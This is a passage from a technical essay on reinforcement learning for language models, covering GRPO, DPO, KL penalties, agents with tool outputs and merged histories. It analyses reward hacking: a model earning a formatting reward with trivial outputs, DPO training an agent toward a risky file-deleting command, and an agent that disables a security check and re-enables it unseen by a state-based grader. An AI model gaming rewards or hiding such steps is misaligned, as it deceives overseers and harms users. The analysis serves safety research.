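| 0.6 → 0.62 | 0.3 → 0.33 | 0.0246 | 0.0240 |

A change one tenth the size makes the error a hundred times smaller.

For long responses, it is hard to guarantee that the error is small. In *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) consider a response of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each token. The classical bound, which grows with the square of the length, then allows an error of 1,677 on a score between 0 and 1. Their own bounds reduce this to 8.2 if the divergence over the whole response is 0.01, and to 4.1 with more information about the two policies, but a bound above 1 still guarantees nothing. To bring 8.2 below 1, the largest token divergence would have to be about 67 times smaller. Li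 and colleagues propose measuring divergence at each token and leaving out the whole response if any token exceeds a limit.

The ratios can differ from 1 even before the first update, because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this error and the error from generating text with outdated weights. Low-precision generation caused a discrepancy of about 0.02 nats per token throughout training, while the error from outdated weights grew about a hundredfold.

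The experiments in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* fit the first-order account. With one update per batch, the plain policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable method. Leaving out the correction for rounding made training collapse quickly. With several updates per batch, leaving out either clipping or Routing Replay also made training collapse.

### Dividing by length

GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, $T$. On freshly sampled text, this gives the gradient for a different score, $(R - b)/T$, where $R$ is the response's reward and $b$ is the group's average reward, held fixed during the update. This score favors shorter responses among correct ones and longer responses among wrong ones.

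This can make a model worse even with a perfect grader. Suppose a model has three possible responses to a question, each with its own adjustable number. The table shows the effect of one gradient step. The step size is 1 without the division and 100 with it, because dividing makes the updates much smaller.

| Response | Tokens | Before | After, undivided | After, divided by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
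| correct | 1,000 | 5% | 5.4% | 4.9% |
| short and wrong | 10 | 35% | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| long and wrong | 1,000 | 60% | 59.5% | 64.7% |

The division makes the penalty for the short wrong response 100 times as large as the penalty for the long one. The long wrong response is already common, so it gains most of the probability that the short one loses, plus a little from the correct response.

In *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, training with this division stayed stable but reached lower scores.

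### Is it reinforcement learning in name only?

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of training reasoning models has little to do with sequential decisions. It assumes that the state is just the sequence of past actions and spreads the final reward evenly over all tokens. According to the paper, these two assumptions together turn the MDP into a contextual bandit, and GRPO then reduces to filtered iterative supervised fine-tuning. In that method, the model generates answers, a checker sorts them, and training makes the correct ones more likely.

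The derivation starts from GRPO's objective, drops the KL penalty, and assumes that every probability ratio stays within the clipping range. With a pass/fail score, all correct responses to a prompt share the same positive advantage, and all wrong ones share the same negative advantage. Maximizing the simplified objective therefore raises the log-probability of tokens in correct responses and lowers it for tokens in wrong ones.

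They tested this on GSM8K and on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. These are the percentages of test problems that two small Qwen2.5 models solved after training:

| Method | GSM8K, 0.5B | Countdown, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.9 | 37.7 | 78.2 | 71.4 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 55.2 | 42.4 | 76.9 | 70.8 |
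| fine-tuning, correct responses only | 51.7 | 44.0 | 75.0 | 53.6 |
| fine-tuning, wrong responses only | 55.3 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 0.0 |
| fine-tuning, both | 55.7 | 37.9 | 76.4 | 65.9 |

Fine-tuning on both kinds of response came close to GRPO except on Countdown with the larger model. On GSM8K, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 91.5% of problems, against 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO.

The experiments support the claim that GRPO and this kind of fine-tuning are similar, but a bandit problem isn't a supervised one, because the model has to find the right answers instead of being given them.

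The policy-gradient identity also suggests a different reading of the results, which is that they show one policy-gradient method performing much like another. For a single prompt with success probability $J$, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is $\nabla J / J$ over correct responses and $-\nabla J/(1-J)$ over wrong ones. Raising the log-probability of correct responses and lowering that of wrong ones therefore both push, on average, in the direction of $\nabla J$. Apart from the division by length, all three kinds of fine-tuning are versions of REINFORCE, and so is GRPO on its first update with a batch. They differ in noise and in how much weight each prompt gets, which can matter for hackability when a model improves on one prompt at the expense of another. The average direction doesn't determine performance by itself, though, since training on wrong responses alone solved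 no Countdown problems.

The even split of credit comes from GRPO rather than from the MDP. PPO uses the same states, transitions and terminal reward, but it can give different tokens different credit, as in the table of prefix values above.

The steps that the derivation drops can also matter. In the CPGD paper, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model without a KL penalty towards the reference policy. GRPO's probability ratios became unstable, and training eventually collapsed. Plain policy gradient, which doesn't use ratios, stayed stable, but without clipping the model ended up writing trivial outputs that earned the formatting reward without any real reasoning. Adding clipping prevented this reward hacking, although it affected only about 1% of the ratios.

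Responses grow longer during training, which others have taken as a sign of better reasoning. Samineni and colleagues instead attribute the growth to sharing a negative advantage among more tokens, which reduces the penalty on each token of a long wrong answer. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under fine-tuning on both correct and wrong answers, but not when the model trained on correct answers only. The length example above shows that the mechanism can work, but it depends on dividing by length, which an algorithm can leave out without changing the MDP. The Countdown comparison also doesn't isolate the cause, because it varies whether training uses wrong answers, not whether it divides by length. And the mechanism favours shorter correct answers, while the correct answers in these runs became slightly longer.

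### Making use of the prefixes

Some training algorithms estimate the values of partial responses, which would be pointless if partial responses provided no useful information for training. VinePPO, a variant of PPO, estimates these values without a critic by restarting generation from a prefix several times and averaging the final scores. A similar algorithm from He et al. restarts only at selected positions and interpolates the values between them.

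Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, measured how accurate different estimates are. They took prefixes from model-written solutions and used the average score of 20 fresh completions as the reference value. These are the mean absolute errors:

| Estimate | General maths | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| average of 40 responses to the prompt | 0.208 | 0.157 |
| PPO's critic | 0.187 | 0.144 |
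| Hista | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| one restart from the prefix | 0.235 | 0.162 |
| two restarts | 0.160 | 0.113 |
| three restarts | 0.121 | 0.083 |

Some of the error in every row is noise in the reference values, but two restarts still gave more accurate estimates than the critic. The critic's estimates were close to the prompt's average, which GRPO uses for every token. This may help explain why PPO and GRPO performed so similarly in Samineni and colleagues' experiments.

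Restarts take a lot of compute because each one generates the rest of the response again. Existing responses don't help much if we treat every prefix as a separate state, since sampled responses soon diverge and each later prefix occurs only once. Hista therefore averages the scores of responses that passed through similar prefixes, using the network's internal activations to measure similarity. For maths, Numca instead averages scores across prefixes that contain the same numbers.

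Chen and colleagues added Hista to DAPO, a successor to GRPO, and trained Qwen2.5 models of five sizes. The average score over eight maths benchmarks rose by between 0.5 and 1.6 points for all five, but fell by 0.4 points for a newer 1.7-billion-parameter model. Adding Hista to the response-level method of Zheng and colleagues lowered the average from 37.9 to 37.7. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a fundamental conflict with treating the response as one unit. A single small difference is weak evidence for that, and one version of the response-level method keeps one ratio per response but allows a different advantage for each token.

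### Which theorems depend on the algorithm

The available policies and their returns alone determine whether two rewards are hackable or equivalent and which policy is optimal, so neither the framing nor the training algorithm affects these results.

Results about the path of training need more care to apply. For example, the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues has its best worst-case guarantee when training follows steepest ascent on the proxy in the space of visit counts. Even exact REINFORCE does steepest ascent on the weights, which generally produces a different path through the visit counts. GRPO also clips, reuses old samples and divides by length, so its updates may not follow the gradient of the expected score.

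A fall in accuracy during training doesn't necessarily mean the reward is wrong. In the length example, accuracy fell although the grader was perfect. A gradient step is guaranteed not to lower the true return only if it is sufficiently small and follows the exact gradient of that return.

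## What changes when outside events enter the text or histories are merged?

So far, we have assumed that the model writes every token after the prompt. An agent, meaning a language model that works through a task in many steps, also reads text it didn't write, such as a program's output, a web page or a user's reply. This outside text adds random branches to the tree. On long tasks, the transcript can become too long for the model to read at once, so some systems replace the older part with a summary. Different histories can have the same summary, so summarizing can merge branches.

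### A tree with chance nodes

Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, describe conversations by adapting the transition rule of the token-level MDP. When the model writes the last token of its turn, the next state contains that token and also the user's next message. If the message is random, the tree has chance nodes, where the environment picks a piece of text, as well as decision nodes, where the model picks a token. A full transcript $\tau$ has probability

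$$\Pr(\tau) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid s_t) \times \prod_j P(o_j \mid h_j)$$

where $o_j$ is a piece of outside text and $h_j$ is the transcript before it. Training can change the model's probabilities $\pi$ but not the environment's probabilities $P$.

A user's reply may depend on facts that aren't in the transcript, such as what the user already knows. Averaging over these facts still gives each reply a fixed probability after a given transcript. But if users reply differently as they get used to the model, these probabilities change during training, and theorems that treat them as fixed no longer apply.

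A deterministic tool changes much less. A calculator always returns the same answer to the same query, so the model's tokens determine the whole transcript. The model can therefore produce any distribution over the possible transcripts, as in the plain tree.

Suppose instead that a coding agent runs a test that passes 80% of the time, whatever the agent does, and then either submits its code or revises it. There are four possible transcripts, but the agent controls only two probabilities, the chance of submitting after a pass and the chance of submitting after a failure. The achievable distributions over transcripts therefore form a flat rectangle instead of a tetrahedron, with the four deterministic policies at its corners. An even mixture of "always submit" and "always revise" produces the same distribution as an even mixture of "submit only after a pass" and "submit only after a failure".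 A random prompt has the same effect because it is a chance node at the start, but an agent's actions can influence which later chance nodes it reaches.

### Plans instead of responses

The response-level bandit treats everything the model writes as one action, chosen before anything else happens. An agent can't choose its second message in advance, because that message should depend on the reply to the first. To keep a one-step description, the action would have to be a plan for what to write after every possible reply.

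The number of plans grows very fast. With 4 possible messages per turn and 10 possible replies, there are $4 \times 10 \times 4 = 160$ two-turn transcripts, but $4 \times 4^{10}$ plans, or about 4.2 million. Each episode tests only the part of the plan that applies to the reply that arrived. The episode is also evidence about every other plan that agrees on that part, but a bandit algorithm that treated plans as unrelated arms would ignore this.

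Treating each turn as a separate bandit, with the conversation so far as its context, violates Cai's condition whenever the model's message affects what the user writes next. It also ignores the benefit of a clarifying question, which earns no reward itself but improves the later answer.

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also fails. In the bandit, that policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales. Applied to whole transcripts with $\beta = 1$ and a reward of 1 for a passed test, the formula would raise the probability of a pass from 0.80 to 0.92, which no policy can do if the agent doesn't affect the test.

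The policy gradient formula still holds when outside events enter the text. A transcript's log-probability is a sum of the model's terms and the environment's terms. The environment's terms don't depend on the model's weights, so their gradient is zero. REINFORCE therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient if the training code excludes tokens the model didn't write from the loss.

### Mixing policies when the environment is random

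The short proof of Skalse and colleagues' theorem mixes the best policy with the worst by picking one of them at random at the start of the episode. The proof needs an ordinary policy with the same distribution over transcripts. In game theory, the random pick is a mixed strategy, which draws a complete plan before the game, and the ordinary policy is a behavioural strategy, which randomises separately at each decision. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they have seen and done, every mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever chance and the other players do.

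For an agent that can read its whole transcript, the behavioural strategy is

$$\pi_\lambda(a \mid s) = \frac{\lambda\, w_1(s)\, \pi_1(a \mid s) + (1-\lambda)\, w_2(s)\, \pi_2(a \mid s)}{\lambda\, w_1(s) + (1-\lambda)\, w_2(s)}$$

where $w_i(s)$ is the product of the probabilities that policy $i$ gives to the agent's own tokens in $s$. The environment's probabilities would appear in every term, so they cancel. Suppose one policy runs a web search 90% of the time, the other does so 10% of the time, and we mix them evenly. Once a search has happened, the mixture gives the two policies weights of 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of which page comes back.

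The rest of the proof is unchanged, so two non-trivial unhackable rewards must again satisfy $J_2 = cJ_1 + k$ with $c > 0$. In the single-turn bandit, this meant the proxy had to be $cR_1$ plus a constant for each prompt. With chance nodes, the proxy can also include terms that depend on outside events, provided they average to zero after each choice the agent can make. For example, if a test passes 80% of the time whatever the agent does, a proxy that adds 5 points for a pass and subtracts 20 for a failure leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because $0.8 \times 5 = 0.2 \times 20$. If the test checks the agent's own code, the same adjustment can reverse the ranking. The zero-average terms are the redistribution among next states in Skalse and Abate's result, which isn't possible in a plain tree of tokens.

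### A heavy tail outside the model's control

Kwa and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that if transitions are deterministic and returns are heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average return with a tiny KL divergence. This conclusion can be false if transitions are random.

They mention stock trading as a task where the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. Suppose a trading agent writes an order, and the market determines the profit after the last token. Whatever the order, the profit exceeds any $t \geq 1$ with probability $1/t^3$. The profit is heavy-tailed, but its mean is 1.5 under every policy, so no policy can raise the average to 2.

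This is a counterexample only if the transcript records the profit, because the theorem concerns the average return of each trajectory. If the transcript stopped at the order, every trajectory would have an average return of 1.5, so there would be no heavy tail.

The proof fails at its last step, which requires a policy that makes high-return trajectories more likely. Here, such a policy would have to make good market days more frequent, which it cannot do.

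The result depends on whether the average return *given the agent's own choices* is heavy-tailed. Suppose the order also includes a stake that multiplies the profit, and the reference policy's stakes exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. For a given stake, the average profit is then 1.5 times the stake. The agent can again make its average return as high as we like, with almost no KL divergence, by choosing enormous stakes very rarely.

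### The luck term in direct preference optimization

Rafailov and colleagues suggest that their token-level derivation opens direct preference optimization (DPO) to more sequential tasks, such as multi-turn interactions. Their equations assume that each action leads to one known next state. With chance nodes, we have to replace the value of the next state, $V^*(s')$, with its average $\bar V(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[V^*(s') \mid s,a]$. The relation between policy and reward becomes

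$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \bar V(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

When we add this up over a transcript, $V^*$ enters with a minus sign for the state that actually occurred and $\bar V$ with a plus sign for the average over the states that could have occurred. The sum is

$$\sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = R(\tau) - V^*(x) - L(\tau)$$

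$$L(\tau) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_{t+1}) - \bar V(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

$L$ measures luck, or how much better the outside events turned out than expected. It averages to zero under every policy but varies between transcripts. When DPO compares two transcripts with the same prompt, $V^*(x)$ cancels and the difference in luck remains.

An agent trained on such comparisons can learn to take bad risks. Suppose it has to free up disk space and can use either a careful command, which scores 0, or a quick one. The quick command scores 1 in 90% of cases but deletes the user's files in the other 10%, which scores −20, so its average score is −1.1. Suppose also that the reference policy chooses each command half the time, that $\beta = 1$, and that people's preferences between transcripts follow the usual formula. The quick command then wins 66% of its comparisons with the careful one, because it usually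 works. DPO favors the quick command because it learns only from how often each command wins, which doesn't reflect how bad the failures were.

| Policy | Probability of the quick command | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| reference policy | 0.50 | −0.55 |
| best policy with the KL penalty | 0.25 | −0.27 |
| DPO on the agent's tokens | 0.66 | −0.72 |
| DPO on the agent's and the tool's tokens | 0.71 | −0.78 |

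DPO leaves this agent worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data and a preference model that is exactly right. Counting the tool's tokens in the loss doesn't help. The loss then rewards the model for *predicting* good outcomes, so it fits the preferences as if the model could make the command succeed. (The last row assumes that the reference model predicts the tool's output accurately.)

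The luck term disappears if the tools are deterministic, or if the two transcripts share all outside events until they diverge and nothing random happens afterwards. Otherwise, a developer can train a reward model on complete transcripts, including outcomes, and use a policy-gradient method, which averages the scores over many runs.

### Do the two kinds of penalty diverge for agents?

In ordinary RLHF, a KL penalty on action distributions is the same as a KL penalty on occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues predict that the two will likely differ once developers train agents on multi-turn conversations or tool use.

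Randomness alone doesn't cause a divergence. In the ratio of a transcript's probabilities under two policies, the environment's factors cancel:

$$\log \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

When outside events enter the text, the KL divergence between whole transcripts is still the sum of the KL divergences at the agent's own tokens, averaged over the trained agent's transcripts, because the probabilities of the outside events cancel. Laidlaw and colleagues' lemma for the token tree lists determinism as a condition, but this cancellation makes it unnecessary. The lemma holds as long as each state has a single history.

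That condition fails if we measure occupancy on states of the world, such as the files on a disk, which an agent can reach in many ways. Suppose the reference agent deletes temporary files with one command 99% of the time and with an equivalent command 1% of the time, and training swaps these percentages. The transcripts have a KL divergence of 4.5 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 97, but the resulting disks are identical, so both divergences are zero when measured on the disks. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that their guarantee also holds for occupancy measures over states alone, provided that the rewards depend only on the state. If an agent is judged by the final state of the disk, its choice of command would therefore not affect the guarantee. A reward model that also takes the agent's report as input doesn't meet the requirement on rewards.

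In this example, the penalty on tokens is the stricter of the two. This holds generally for KL divergence if we add up the token penalties, because neither discarding details of the transcript nor averaging over time steps can increase the divergence. A penalty divided by length can be far too lenient, as in the example of the response that gradually switches to flattery. Tool output makes this worse if the developer divides by the length of the whole transcript. For an agent that writes 1,000 tokens and reads 9,000, a total of 5 nats becomes 0.005 per token written and 0.0005 per token in the transcript.

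Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments outside language provide some evidence that a strict penalty on actions is also too blunt. These are median true rewards, each with the best penalty strength:

| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, action distributions | −1.33 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| chi-squared, action distributions | −1.29 | −12.29 | 6.24 |
| KL, state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | 6.86 |
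| chi-squared, state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |

In the pandemic simulator, penalties on action distributions gave roughly the reference policy's reward, while penalties on occupancies allowed a real improvement. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The chi-squared occupancy penalty did much better there than any other in the table. In traffic control, the gaps are small. Each penalty was tuned separately, so a constant factor between a sum and an average wouldn't explain these differences. None of the experiments involved a language-model agent, so the forecast remains untested in the setting that matters most. It seems likely to hold if developers measure occupancy on shared states of the world, but not if they compare transcripts.

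A KL penalty of either kind can also miss dangerous behaviour triggered by rare outside events. Suppose a web page appears in one transcript out of 10,000, and after reading it the trained agent always takes an action that the reference agent would take with probability one in a million. The KL divergence at that point is 13.8 nats, but it adds only 0.0014 nats to the expected total, whereas the chi-squared divergence between transcripts is about 100. Rare prompts cause the same problem in single-turn training, but there the developer chooses the prompts.

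### States that several histories share

Yuan and Xie want to abandon the tree altogether. They blame it for the "capability ceiling" reported in several studies, where reinforcement learning mostly makes language models better at using solutions they could already find. In a board game, a language model is usually given the opening position and a growing list of moves. Yuan and Xie propose giving it the current position, which is what programs that play board games receive. A transition function takes the current state and the model's action, which is a whole move rather than a token, and returns the next state. The model is never given the earlier states.

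Merging histories into a state works only if the state is Markov, meaning that any two histories that lead to it have the same probabilities for everything that happens next, including rewards. Yuan and Xie suggest using the current code plus error logs for debugging, the set of lemmas proved so far for mathematics, and the latest draft for revising a text. They also warn that a summary is not automatically Markov. For instance, if a summary omits whether the agent has made a backup, two histories that call for different actions look the same.

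Their simplest example is a combination lock with ten positions in a row and two possible moves at each. The right move leads to the next position, and the wrong one leads back to the start. They trained one small neural network with the current position as input and another with the list of previous moves. The first learned the combination within 30,000 steps, and the second still hadn't reached the goal after 800,000.

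They also give a bound on how far the best policy found in training falls short of the optimal policy $\pi^*$. It assumes deterministic transitions and at most $H$ moves:

$$J(\pi^*) - \max_k J(\pi_k) \le H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}} + H\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + 2H^3\varepsilon_P$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ is the error from imperfect optimisation, $\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is the error in the estimated advantages, and $\varepsilon_P$ is the probability that a learned transition function predicts the wrong next state. $C$ is the largest average squared ratio of the optimal policy's occupancy to the learner's, where the average is over the learner's own visits. A learner that works from histories has no transition error, but its $C$ uses ratios for whole sequences of moves.

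Merging histories can make $C$ much smaller. Suppose a sudoku has six blanks, the number Yuan and Xie used for training, and the optimal policy fills them in reading order while the learner fills them correctly but in random order. Then $C$ is $6!$, or 720, for histories but 60 for boards, because many orders lead to the same board. With ten blanks, $C$ is 3.6 million for histories and 1,260 for boards.

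Yuan and Xie illustrate the bound with the combination lock, but the example doesn't show this advantage. The propositions count visits separately for each step, and an agent can be at position $n$ on step $n$ only if all its moves so far were right. Only one history leads there, so $C$ is the same in both versions. The agent that sees its position learned faster, probably because after every reset it could reuse what it had learned, whereas the other network was given a list of moves it had never seen.

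The last term of the bound grows quickly with the number of moves. If the transition function errs once in 1,000 moves, the term is 0.43 for six moves and 2,000 for 100 moves, although the return over 100 moves can't exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for long tasks unless the transition function is extremely accurate.

### Experiments with puzzles

The main experiments used three puzzles: sudoku; Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; and Futoshiki, a number grid with inequality signs between cells. Yuan and Xie trained a separate copy of each model for each puzzle, first on worked examples and then with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. During training the real environment supplied the boards. At test time a separate model, trained to predict the next board, took its place. A third version of each model saw the current board as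 well as all earlier boards and moves. The table gives the percentage of sampled attempts that solved the puzzle, with 128 attempts at each of 100 puzzles:

| Model | Input | Sudoku | Sokoban | Futoshiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | first board and moves | 93.5 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | all boards and moves | 91.1 | 57.4 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | current board only | 97.1 | 76.1 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | first board and moves | 0.0 | 1.0 | 61.3 |
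| Qwen2.5-3B | all boards and moves | 83.0 | 43.6 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | current board only | 86.0 | 89.7 | 79.8 |

Adding the boards to the input helped in five of the six cases, and then dropping the history helped in all six. Neither change consistently had the larger effect. On puzzles harder than those in training, Qwen3-4B with only the current board solved 31.6% of Sokoban attempts and 42.6% of Futoshiki attempts, while the version with a list of moves solved none. Reinforcement learning raised the share of Sokoban puzzles that the current-board model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 28% to 81%. With a list of moves, that share fell from 22% to 4%.

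These effects are large, but the setup favours the current board. Yuan and Xie made the models output each move without reasoning, because models that could reason worked out the later boards themselves and solved the whole puzzle in one go. The experiments therefore show what happens when a model has to track the board without writing anything down, whereas models in ordinary use are free to reason.

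Other results from the same paper suggest that using the history does not impose a fixed limit on performance. When Yuan and Xie replaced GRPO's feedback with the exact optimal advantage of every move and left out the worked examples, Qwen3-4B with a list of moves rose from 0.1% to 54.8% on Futoshiki, compared with 64.8% for the current-board version. Training on 24,000 worked examples without reinforcement learning brought the list-of-moves version to 57.9%. A large part of the gap on this puzzle therefore seems to come from the difficulty of learning from a single final score, rather than from limits on what a model can express when it reads a history.

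Yuan and Xie also argue that their method avoids the lower bound of Foster and colleagues, under which a learner needs either good coverage from the reference model or an exponential amount of search. The method doesn't contradict that bound, because its learner has extra information about which histories are equivalent. The puzzle's rules determine this equivalence, and the learner gets the information from the environment during training and from a separately trained model at test time.

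### What merging gives up

When histories merge, a state's visit count is the sum over all the histories that lead to it, so visit counts no longer determine how often each transcript occurs. A reward defined on states also can't depend on how the agent reached a state. An agent that switches off a security check, makes a change and switches the check back on may leave the same code as an agent that never touched the check. A grader that sees only the merged state has to give both agents the same score, whereas a terminal reward in the tree can always score them differently.

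Shaping also can no longer always move rewards to the end, as in the earlier example of merged prefixes a and b. For example, if a sudoku reward gives an extra point for filling the top-left blank first, two histories can reach the same half-filled board with different totals. Adding a potential-based term still leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and the DPO identity still holds in these puzzles because their transitions are deterministic.

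The theorem on unhackable rewards still applies as Skalse and colleagues stated it if the merged states are Markov and both rewards depend only on them, because returns are then still linear in the visit counts. If merging histories discards relevant information, the model no longer has perfect recall and the short proof fails. For example, a model that no longer has access to its first token when it writes the second can follow "always aa" or "always bb", but it can't reproduce an even mixture of the two, because its second token can't depend on its first.

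The model with one adjustable number, which wrote a with the same probability everywhere, is an extreme case of such forgetting. In that model, a reward for aa and a reward for each a were unhackable even though neither was a rescaled copy of the other. The gradient argument still applies to a forgetful model, so an unhackable proxy must rank that model's policies in the same order as the true reward. But this guarantee covers only policies that work from the same summaries. If the developer later improves the summaries or lengthens the context, the agent can follow new policies, and a proxy that was unhackable may become hackable.
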